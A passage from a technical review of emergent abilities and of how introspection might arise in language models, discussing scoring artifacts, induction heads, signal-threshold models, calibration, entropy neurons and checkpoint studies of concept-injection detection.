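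"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported cases of emergence. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had marked as emergent there depended on one of two scores, exact match with the target text or a multiple-choice grade of 1 or 0. For Google's LaMDA models, the paper replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer, and the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. It also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by using a strict enough measure.

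Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They are right about what counts as being good at addition, but the main point still holds, because a network can get steadily closer to the right tokens long before it produces a right answer. Their stronger objection is that a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still showed a jump under scores that give partial credit.

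### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

A model's size is only a rough guide to how much it has learned, since a small model can catch up by training on more text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore compared models by their pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same kind of data and tested them during training. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, all three scored around the 25% expected from guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose. Scores on Chinese exam questions and mathematical word problems began to rise at about the same loss.

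The turning point was still there when Du and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of the right option. The Brier score improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving every option the same probability, so the models had been guessing. The loss of 2.2 is not universal, because losses depend on the text and on how a program splits it into tokens. Knowing that an ability begins at a certain loss also does not tell us what changed in the network.

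Chance is part of the answer. A developer usually trains one large model of each size, so a graph of ability against size has only one point per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

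These groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, so strict scoring did not produce them. Successful runs also appeared only in networks with at least three layers and two attention heads per layer, a minimum well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

They found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and retrained it 80 times on a mix of 90% news text and 10% exam questions. One group of the retrained models answered the questions at or above chance, while the other scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form. A version with three times as many parameters had no such failures.

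This is another reason for caution about the link between introspection and capability in Claude models, because the evidence for it comes largely from Opus 4 and 4.1. Another training run of the same size might have produced a different result. The Qwen experiment also shows that a model can fail a test because it never learned the form of the answer, even if it has some of the knowledge.

Transitions look smoother in larger samples of models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of public test results for two sets of open models, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve tests showed the sharp transition in the usual definition. This fits the work on random seeds, because the average over many models can rise gradually even when each model either has an ability or lacks it.

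Averaging over text has the same effect. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separated a model's smooth overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples, and found sudden improvements in some of them. The shape of an overall curve, whether smooth or abrupt, therefore doesn't prove whether anything underneath changed abruptly.

Some limits also have nothing to do with measurement. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. By late 2026 the dispute was no longer about whether jumps are ever real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others. It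 is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a changed mechanism.

### Induction heads, a by-product of predicting repeated text

Researchers can describe both how in-context learning works and why it arises. A model learns in context when it uses earlier text to do better on later text, without any change to its weights. In the best-known form, few-shot prompting, a user writes a few solved examples of a task and the model continues with the next. Many of the other abilities that nobody trained for may depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2023) tested older models on 22 tasks without solved examples and found emergent abilities on only two, one requiring memory and the other knowledge of grammar.

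Part of the mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It completes the pattern A B … A with B. For example, if a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head predicts "Dursley". This requires two attention heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position copies information about the previous token into the residual stream. The position of "Dursley" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
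2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" looks for a position that carries the information "preceded by Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and attends to it.
3. The head copies what it finds there into the residual stream at the current position, which raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next word.

(The model works with pieces of words, so it predicts the "D" before the rest of the name.) The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs the model has never seen together, and contains no list of names.

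Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the 500th token about one and a half times as much probability as the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with a single layer, which cannot pass information from one head to a later one, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

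Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing its current token with a vector called a key at every earlier position. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

k_j ← a · k_j + (1 − a) · k_(j−1)

where training chooses *a* between 0 and 1 for each head. This does the job of the first head in the circuit. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads after training took away almost all of it. They did not run that last test on their large models, where the evidence was mostly correlational.

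Training produces such a circuit because names, phrases and whole sentences recur in ordinary text, and a model that copies them lowers its loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that in one training set of 41.7 billion tokens, 31.7% of the tokens could be predicted by finding an earlier match in the same text and copying what followed it.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied this pressure directly by training 60 small models on artificial text. They controlled how often a word A reappeared after an earlier pair A B, and how reliably B then followed. Induction heads formed when such repeats occurred at 10% of tokens and copying was right 90% of the time, but not when they occurred at 90% of tokens and copying was right only 10% of the time. Both texts contained the same number of repeated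 pairs. Training evidently strengthened the circuit when copying was usually right, and the amount of repetition mattered less.

The heads form suddenly, but not unpredictably. For models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, Aoyama and colleagues could estimate the number of training tokens before they appeared as

N ≈ e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of passages in each training step and C is the length of a passage in tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986, and the size of the model did not matter. The usual definition of emergence treats suddenness and unpredictability as if they went together, and here they come apart.

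The circuit can then do things it wasn't trained to do. Researchers identify an induction head by giving the model a long string of random tokens twice. The head predicts the second copy, although such strings hardly ever occur in real documents. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a harder test, using made-up sequences that a model can learn only from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could only guess, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

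Induction heads probably do not explain all of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot prompting mainly to function vector heads, which overlap little with induction heads and tend to lie slightly deeper in the network. The by-product of training that researchers understand well is the narrower ability to continue an unfamiliar pattern.

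Even so, the case of induction heads is a useful model for introspection, because it shows what a finished explanation contains. It includes why the training data favours a circuit and why the same circuit works on a task from outside the data. It also includes the circuit's characteristic mistakes. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the story, a model with induction heads predicts "Potter" less well than it did before it had them, because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". If the detection of injected thoughts is a by-product of a circuit that normally does something else, it should make similar mistakes, and these would be a clue to what the circuit normally does. The architecture also contributes, since the second head can find "preceded by Mrs" only because the residual stream preserves what the first head wrote.

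### When a steady signal produces a sudden report

The objection about scoring arithmetic tests also applies to tests of introspection. Lindsey, for example, counts a trial as a success only if the model both detects an injection and names it. If a model detected 30% of injections and named 30% of those correctly, it would score 9%. If both rates doubled, the score would quadruple to 36%.

Detection alone can also seem to jump. Imagine that a network computes some signal of how badly its current state fits the context. The signal varies from trial to trial, and we can choose the units so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when nobody has disturbed the network. An injection raises the mean to *m*. The model reports a disturbance only when the signal passes a threshold *t*. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

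P(report) = 1 − Φ(t − m)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reported jumps in the same general way, as a smoothly changing hidden score that a test turns into a yes or a no.

Suppose the threshold is 2 and injections raise the mean signal to 1, then 2, then 3 as models improve. The second column of the table gives the share of trials in which the model reports a disturbance. The third shows what would happen with a lower threshold.

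| Mean signal | Reports with threshold 2 | Reports with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no disturbance, or one with no effect) | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 84% | 98% |

With the threshold at 2, models with signals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 report the injection 2%, 16%, 50% and 84% of the time. An experimenter who tested only the models at 0 and 3 would see an ability appear from nothing, while one who tested only the models at 0 and 1 might see hardly anything. But no model in the series has a mechanism that the previous one lacked, except that in the weakest model the injection does not yet move the signal.

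Training could increase reports by strengthening the signal or by lowering the threshold at which the model reports it. In the table, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises reports of a moderate disturbance from 50% to 84%, but it also raises false alarms from 2% to 16%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. A low threshold with almost no signal would explain why the base models Lindsey tested gave many false alarms.

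Opus 4.1, at the other extreme, raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, so its true rate was very probably below 3%, which puts the threshold at about 1.9 or higher. With that threshold, it would need a mean signal of about 1 to report at least 20% of injections. A model with half that signal would report about 9%, and the requirement to name the concept would lower its score further. So a modest difference in signal between Opus 4.1 and the weaker Claude models could account for much of the difference in their scores. The signal is invented and its distribution was chosen for convenience, so the calculation shows only that the scores don't require a new mechanism.

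### How to recognise a new mechanism

One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure. Vogel found detection in the logits but not in the answers, which is what we would expect from a signal below the threshold. But the measure has to track detection itself, because in Llama 3.1 8B a smooth rise in the logits would only have reflected the general bias towards "yes".

Suppose researchers had a sound measure, such as how well some internal signal separates disturbed from undisturbed trials, and applied it to a series of models or to checkpoints (copies saved during training). If separation rose gradually from the early checkpoints onwards and reports appeared only later, that would favour the threshold account. If the trials were indistinguishable at first and then separated within a short stretch of training, a new mechanism would be more likely. Researchers would have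 to look at concepts one by one, and preferably at several training runs, because an average over many small jumps looks smooth.

Researchers could also try to move the threshold without changing the signal, for instance by changing the prompt or adding a constant to the logit for "yes". True reports should then increase more than false ones if the model already has the signal, while both should rise together if it doesn't.

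The most direct evidence would come from transplanting the suspected mechanism. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* for simple abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, with ten random seeds for each size. The ability never appeared in some small models. In the other models it appeared at different times, earlier on average in larger ones, and the probability of the right next token rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

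For each model, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but forced some of its attention heads to attend to the same positions as the later checkpoint's heads, changing nothing else. Changing 16 heads this way recovered most of the missing performance. Because they picked the heads that helped most on that same prompt, the result probably overstates the support for their explanation somewhat. It still shows that the earlier network could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right positions.

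The same experiment on introspection would copy attention patterns from a checkpoint that reports injections to the checkpoint just before it, which doesn't. If patterns from a few heads produced accurate reports without adding false alarms, the later checkpoint would have gained a connection to information that the earlier one already held, which would support the architectural explanation. If copying attention patterns didn't work, the difference might lie in the MLPs or in the signal itself.

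### Appearance and explanation

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that researchers use "emergent" to mean two different things: sudden jumps in performance, and abilities that nobody explicitly trained. Introspection is clearly emergent in the second sense, but the evidence that it appears suddenly is much weaker.

Physicists use "emergence" in an older sense, to mean that a system can be described in a new and simpler way that works. Someone who studies flowing water, for example, can ignore the position of every molecule because pressure and density are enough to predict what the water will do. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues think that a language model should have to meet the same standard. They add that training adjusts every part of the model, so a surprising ability may simply be something it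 learned.

Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and ask whether a compact circuit accompanies a given ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Researchers have not yet applied this test to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. The third requirement seems stricter than necessary for explaining how an ability arose, since it can be clear how a circuit developed even when the circuit itself is messy.

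In all these uses, "emergent" describes how an ability appeared but does not explain it. Calling introspection emergent means that some models have it, others don't, and nobody set out to produce it. That is compatible with all three candidate explanations, and also with a gradual rise in a signal that was there from the start. Induction heads might have been called emergent for years, but the explanation came from discovering that copying lowers the loss on repeated text and that two attention heads are enough to do it.

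## Why might predicting text reward a model for tracking its own state?

The explanation of induction heads starts from the fact that ordinary text repeats itself, so copying lowers the loss. A similar explanation of introspection would need something in ordinary text that a model predicts better by tracking its own state. It isn't obvious what that would be, because people wrote the text, and their states determined the next word. A model might still gain from tracking how reliable its predictions are, comparing the text with what it had predicted, modelling the minds of characters, or tracking the hidden state of whatever process is producing the text.

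### Confidence and the training loss

Pretraining rewards a model for giving the next token an appropriate probability, as well as for ranking it first. A model that gives 99% probability to a wrong token has a loss of at least 4.6 nats on that prediction. A model can minimize its average loss only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

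Suppose a document contains quiz questions with their answers. On half the questions the model's best guess is right 95% of the time, and on the other half 5% of the time. If nothing in the network tells the two halves apart, it can do no better than give its best guess a probability of 50% every time. Its loss on whether the guess is right is then −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If some internal signal does tell them apart, the model can say 95% on one half and 5% on the other, and the loss falls to

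−(0.95 · ln 0.95 + 0.05 · ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20 nats

A model that gave its best guess a 95% probability every time would do worst, with a loss of 1.52 nats. The loss on whether the guess is right is part of the ordinary prediction loss, even though no quiz question is about that. The total loss on an answer is this loss plus, when the guess is wrong, the loss on which other answer is correct. So a signal that distinguishes the two halves of the quiz reduces the total by about half a nat per question. The average reduction over all text is much smaller, because most tokens do not answer quiz questions.

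Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked for such a signal in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the large pretrained models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Calibration also depended on the question format, as even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely when it replaced one of the options.

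They then had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and fine-tuned it to predict, from the question alone, how often it would be right. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model predicted 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, it predicted 78%, although the fine-tuning had included no such articles. The predictions carried over unevenly to other subjects. The model predicted a higher success rate for a problem it could solve than for one it couldn't 93% of the time in arithmetic, but only 69% in programming and 61% in story completion, compared with 50% for random guessing.

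Such a score might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, using questions that only one of them could answer. The first model gave an average score of 46% to questions only it could answer and 41% to questions only the other could. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. The scores therefore contained some information about the particular model, but the difference was only about six percentage points. The models also needed fine-tuning to produce the scores, so it is unclear whether they used this information before.

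In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make a closer connection to pretraining by asking why a model should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer when its loss scores one token at a time. To measure this, they sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and treat the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

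A model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its loss by about 0.02 nats per question. It would multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one, which changes the odds from 70:30 to 60:40. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy for the network to learn, though they prove only weaker, related claims.

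The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up saying "Paris", in whatever words. This is because it writes one token at a time and has to start adjusting at the first token. The estimate is about the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. Calibration about meanings therefore depends on self-modelling, in the sense used here.

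This implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer at once, but not when they reason step by step towards an answer they cannot foresee. More than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters supported this prediction. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but on mathematics problems they were poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The better a module could do this, the better calibrated the model was. The type of loss also mattered. A version of Mistral 7B that had been through supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss formula as pretraining, was better calibrated than one that had also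 been through DPO.

This is good evidence that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting its own output. But a base model's answers are also its estimates of how the document continues. If it has a 70% chance of answering "Paris", it also estimates a 70% chance that the text continues with "Paris". The network can store that number without marking it as a fact about itself.

Imitation training can also lead a model to state such predictions. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with words picked at random from a list of 50. They then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?" It became better at predicting these words, although its training had contained no such questions. The test restricted its answers to the same 50 words, so the model may have produced the word it had learned to associate with the prompt without examining anything.

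### Signals of knowledge and doubt inside the network

Good calibration shows that some signal is present but not what the network computes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for the signal directly with sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of the directions have a recognisable meaning. In Google's Gemma 2 models, one direction was active almost only on names about which the model could recall facts, and another almost only on names about which it couldn't. "LeBron James" activated the first, and "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, activated the second. The same two directions distinguished known from unknown players, films, songs and cities.

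Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, which nobody had taught to decline questions. When they added the "unknown" direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

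The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so these experiments might only show the effect of a very large change. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence by altering the weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction, which sharply reduced refusals. Fine-tuning had apparently taken a signal from pretraining and connected it to a new behaviour.

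Besides influencing refusals, the signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads fetch facts about a name from the position where the name appears. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, and strengthening the "known" direction made them attend more. This is self-monitoring in the broad sense, because the signal tracks what the model can recall and affects what it does next. The signal had much less effect on what the model reported about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a certain player, changing the signal shifted the answer only slightly, and the model leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

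The network can signal that a name is known without examining its memory. Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which the circuit that judged whether a name was known seemed to work separately from the circuits that retrieved facts about it. Similarly, a person can recognise a name on a guest list without being able to say anything about its owner. A circuit based on familiarity should therefore sometimes be wrong, signalling "known" for names the model has encountered often but learned little about.

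Other components adjust confidence more directly. Just before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream to a standard size. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which use this step. These neurons write in directions that the output matrix maps nearly to zero, so they have little direct effect on any token. But they make the residual stream vector longer, and the normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. The logits move closer together while their order stays nearly the same.

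Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and favours one by 4 logits, giving it a probability of 98%. Halving that lead reduces the probability to 88%, which raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.13 nats when the favoured token is right and lowers it from 4.02 to 2.13 nats when it is wrong. Halving the lead therefore lowers the average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than about 5% of the time.

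Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in GPT-2 Small, where one entropy neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident mistakes. They found such neurons in five model families. The neurons have unusually large weights even though training penalises large weights, which suggests that they reduce the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. A second group of neurons moves the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens, which are a reasonable guess when the model has little other information.

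The entropy neurons also respond to induction heads. When GPT-2 Small was given a 100-token passage twice, its confidence rose sharply on the second copy, and so did the activity of one of these neurons. Holding that neuron at its average activity from the first copy cut the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads returned the neuron's activity close to its first-copy level. So one part of the network reduces confidence in response to a signal from another part that has just increased it. This is a useful kind of self-monitoring, but the model can't report it by this route because the neurons are in the last layer, where no later layer receives their output and attention at later tokens can't access it.

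### Comparing the text with earlier predictions

A prediction can remain useful after the next token arrives, because it determines how surprising that token was. Surprise is −log P(token), where P is the probability the model gave the token one position earlier. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) distinguishes surprise from the prediction's entropy, which is the surprise the model should expect on average, and from surprise relative to that entropy. A random three-digit number has a surprise of 6.9 nats, but the entropy before it is also 6.9 nats, so the surprise doesn't indicate that anything has changed. A word with the same surprise in the middle of a familiar proverb, where the entropy is low, probably does indicate a change.

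Lindsey suggests that tracking whether tokens were likely helps a model predict later text, because it shows how predictable the text is. Suppose one document in ten comes from a bad scan, and the model's best guess is right 80% of the time in clean documents but 40% in scanned ones. A wrong guess is three times as likely in a bad scan (60% against 20%), so three in a row raise the odds of a bad scan 27-fold, from 1:9 to 3:1. The model should now expect its next guess to be right 50% of the time, down from 76% at the start. If it didn't adjust, its expected loss on whether the guess is right would be 0.85 nats instead of 0.69.

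The network could compute how surprising a token is in two ways. After the token appears, it could estimate from the preceding text how likely that token was. Or it could use the prediction it had already made, which is still in the residual stream at the previous position. Lindsey calls the second strategy introspective because it uses an earlier state of the network. The proposed mechanism is a type of attention head called a concordance head. It compares representations of the token that appeared and the token the network had predicted, and attends strongly when they match.

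Looking up the old prediction plausibly takes less computation than working out the likelihood again, though Lindsey does not argue this. Working it out again means repeating much of the previous position's computation, in layers that the network also needs for predicting the next token. Looking up the old prediction might take a single attention head. However, the architecture limits how good a prediction that head can read. A head halfway up the network can read only what lower layers wrote at the previous position, so the prediction it reads is unfinished. A head near the top can read a better one, but few layers remain to use it.

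Evidence for this mechanism comes from Lindsey's prefill experiment, in which Claude's earlier activations, as well as the text, affected whether it disowned a word prefilled into its response. But the models tested were post-trained assistants, and Lindsey notes that the mechanism may be particularly useful to such models for detecting prefills. The result therefore doesn't show that predicting text was enough to produce the mechanism. Researchers could test this in base models by altering the network's prediction at one position, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the model becomes less certain about the tokens that follow.

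### Modelling the minds of characters

Characters in stories often think one thing and say another. Suppose Anna greets her brother cheerfully while thinking about a letter she has burned. To predict the rest of the story, a model has to keep her thought separate from her greeting, because the thought will affect what she does later. The model may also have to predict her own account of the scene, such as "I could think of nothing but the letter". Lindsey proposes that the ability to distinguish injected "thoughts" from text comes from tracking characters in this way. After post-training, the assistant is another character, and the same mechanisms can represent and report the assistant's thoughts.

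When the model represents Anna as afraid, nothing in the network has to resemble fear. The assistant is a special case because the network's representation of what the assistant is thinking helps determine what the assistant writes. That representation is therefore also a state of the network that guides its output. If the same representation also causes the assistant's report, the report can be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and be produced by a route inside the model. Such a report meets the definition of introspection used here, even if the machinery behind it developed to represent people in novels.

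The proposal also implies that a model's self-reports should fail for processes that characters in books don't describe, such as how an attention head retrieves a word. Characters describe worries, plans and memories, so a model that relied on its machinery for modeling characters would describe the retrieval in human terms, whatever its network was doing.

The evidence for this proposal is thin. All nine Claude models could name an injected concept and still repeat the sentence they were reading, but attention heads that read from different layers would produce this result regardless of why they developed. The proposal also explains how a model names a thought better than how it detects that someone injected it, since characters seldom have reason to ask whether a thought is their own. If the machinery serves characters in general, a model should be about as good at reporting an injected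 concept when asked what a character was thinking as when asked about its own thoughts. Lindsey's experiments didn't test this, because they asked only about the model itself.

### Tracking the source of the text

Characters' thoughts are one example of something hidden that affects what comes next in a text. A simpler example is a sequence of digits that keeps repeating the pattern 0, 1, random digit. The hidden state is the current place in the pattern. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three places a probability of one third. If the first digit is 0, it was either the fixed 0, with a probability of two thirds, or a random digit. If the next digit is also 0, the first must have been the random digit, and a 1 is certain to follow. The reader's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. With each new token *x* the belief state η changes to

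η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) · **1**)

Each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process produces *x* while moving from one given hidden state to another. **1** is a column of ones, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a reason why learning to predict only the next token should make a network track the whole belief state. Suppose a sequence repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, and the network doesn't know where in the pattern it starts. Before it reads any digits, the chance that the next one is 1 is one half. After "01" the chance is again one half, because the next digit is random, but the digit after that must be 0. Before any digits are read, the second digit could be either 0 or 1. A network that stored only its prediction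 for the next digit would treat these two situations the same and predict the later digit less well.

They trained small transformers on the output of two other random processes and used linear regression to read the belief states from the residual stream. For one process, the possible belief states form a fractal, and the activations reproduced its shape. The fit improved gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. The other process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the differences between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

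These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A model of natural language would have to store its beliefs in a compressed form. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the networks updated their beliefs by the formula above. Still, the experiments show that next-token training can make a network represent something that is neither in the text nor in the network's next prediction.

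A belief state is a set of probabilities over the possible hidden states of the source, so it describes the source rather than the network. It does show how uncertain the network is, because the probabilities are different when the network is sure of the hidden state. But anyone who knew the process and had read the same tokens could calculate them, so the belief state gives the model no privileged access to itself.

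This is less clear when the model is writing, because the model is then the source of the text. A network that infers a writer's mood or purpose from the text would be inferring its own. By the definition used here, this is not introspection either, as long as the inference relies only on the words the model has written. It would be introspection only if the network also used the earlier activations that produced those words, as in Lindsey's proposal about stored predictions.

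### Does a predictor of other people's text need introspection?

A sceptic can accept these experiments and still doubt that they have much to do with introspection, because in pretraining every token comes from a document and the model never has to predict its own output. In those documents, "I" refers to someone such as a novelist, a patient or a forum user. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own tokens from those that someone else supplied. A good model of people helps to predict what people write, but a good model of a transformer helps only if transformers happen to work like people.

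But the interpreter also has to decide how confident to be in her guess, which requires knowing something about herself. She may be weak in the witness's dialect, or her last three guesses may have been wrong. Another interpreter listening to the same witness would be right to be more or less confident. Training loss likewise depends on how well the model's probabilities fit the text, and so on the model as well as the text's author. The sceptic's argument therefore holds for the content of a prediction but not for its confidence. Comparing the text with earlier predictions helps for the same reason, since a model's recent mistakes are some of the best evidence of how reliable its predictions are on the current document.

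The six-point gap between the two 12-billion-parameter models gives some support to the sceptic's possible reply that a good estimate of the text's difficulty would serve a model nearly as well as tracking its own limits. However, those models had the same architecture and shared some training data, so they were probably much more alike than a model and the average author. The small gap between them therefore doesn't show that a model gains little by tracking its own limits.

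A more serious difficulty is that a model can have a useful signal of confidence without representing that confidence as its own. Ferrando and colleagues looked in a chat version of Gemma for directions that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the best direction was more active before the wrong one 73% of the time. In ordinary documents, the same direction was active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." It seems to represent something being unknown, whether to the model or to people described in the text. A text predictor might well learn a single signal for both, because both call for less confident predictions of the next token and pretraining seldom requires the model to distinguish them. To say "I don't know" truthfully, a model would also have to connect the signal with the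 assistant that "I" refers to.

These pressures would also produce narrow abilities. A network can track how often it is right without representing which concepts it is processing, and it can check whether a token was expected without monitoring its activations in general. This fits Lindsey's view that introspection in the Claude models consists of several mechanisms, some of which may rely on machinery unrelated to introspection. Narrow signals might still be enough for the content-agnostic detection that Lederman and Mahowald found in open models. They would not explain how Opus 4.1 could name the injected concept, though naming is easier to explain than detection.

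Pretraining might even discourage models from reporting such signals. *Latent Introspection* found signs of detection in a model's middle layers that dropped sharply in the final ones. It offers three untested explanations, one of which is that claims of introspection are unlikely continuations of ordinary text, so the model learns to give them a low probability. If so, a base model could contain a good signal and still deny noticing anything. But the base models that Lindsey tested claimed too many injections, which doesn't fit this explanation.

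## At which stage of training does the ability appear?

If learning to predict text is enough to produce introspection, base models should already have it, whereas an ability produced by post-training should appear only later. Most developers release only the finished model, but the OLMo 3 family comes with checkpoints from every stage, so researchers can give each one the same test. Their results seem to conflict. Macar and colleagues found that OLMo could not tell whether they had injected a concept until after preference training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that the base model could already tell which sentence they had disturbed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues found the same, along with traces of the disturbance in untrained networks.

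### Yes-or-no answers before and after post-training

Macar and colleagues gave the concept-injection prompt to two versions of Gemma 3 27B, the base model and the finished assistant. The base model claimed to detect an injected thought about as often without an injection (42.3% of trials) as with one (39.5% to 41.7%, depending on the injection's strength). The assistant reported 38.2% of injections at its best setting and raised no false alarms.

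The assistant's detection rate varied widely between concepts. Of 500 concepts, it detected 55 on at least 90% of trials and 63 on none. It had no false positives on control trials when the prompt numbered the trial from 1 to 10, but calling it "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

In OLMo 3.1 32B, the base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both raised many false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell to about zero after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the model still reported some of the real injections. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO.

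This agrees with the high false-alarm rates Lindsey found in Anthropic's base models. Lindsey also tested variants of Claude that Anthropic had post-trained to refuse as little as possible, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these raised many false alarms, although three of them still reported injections significantly more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

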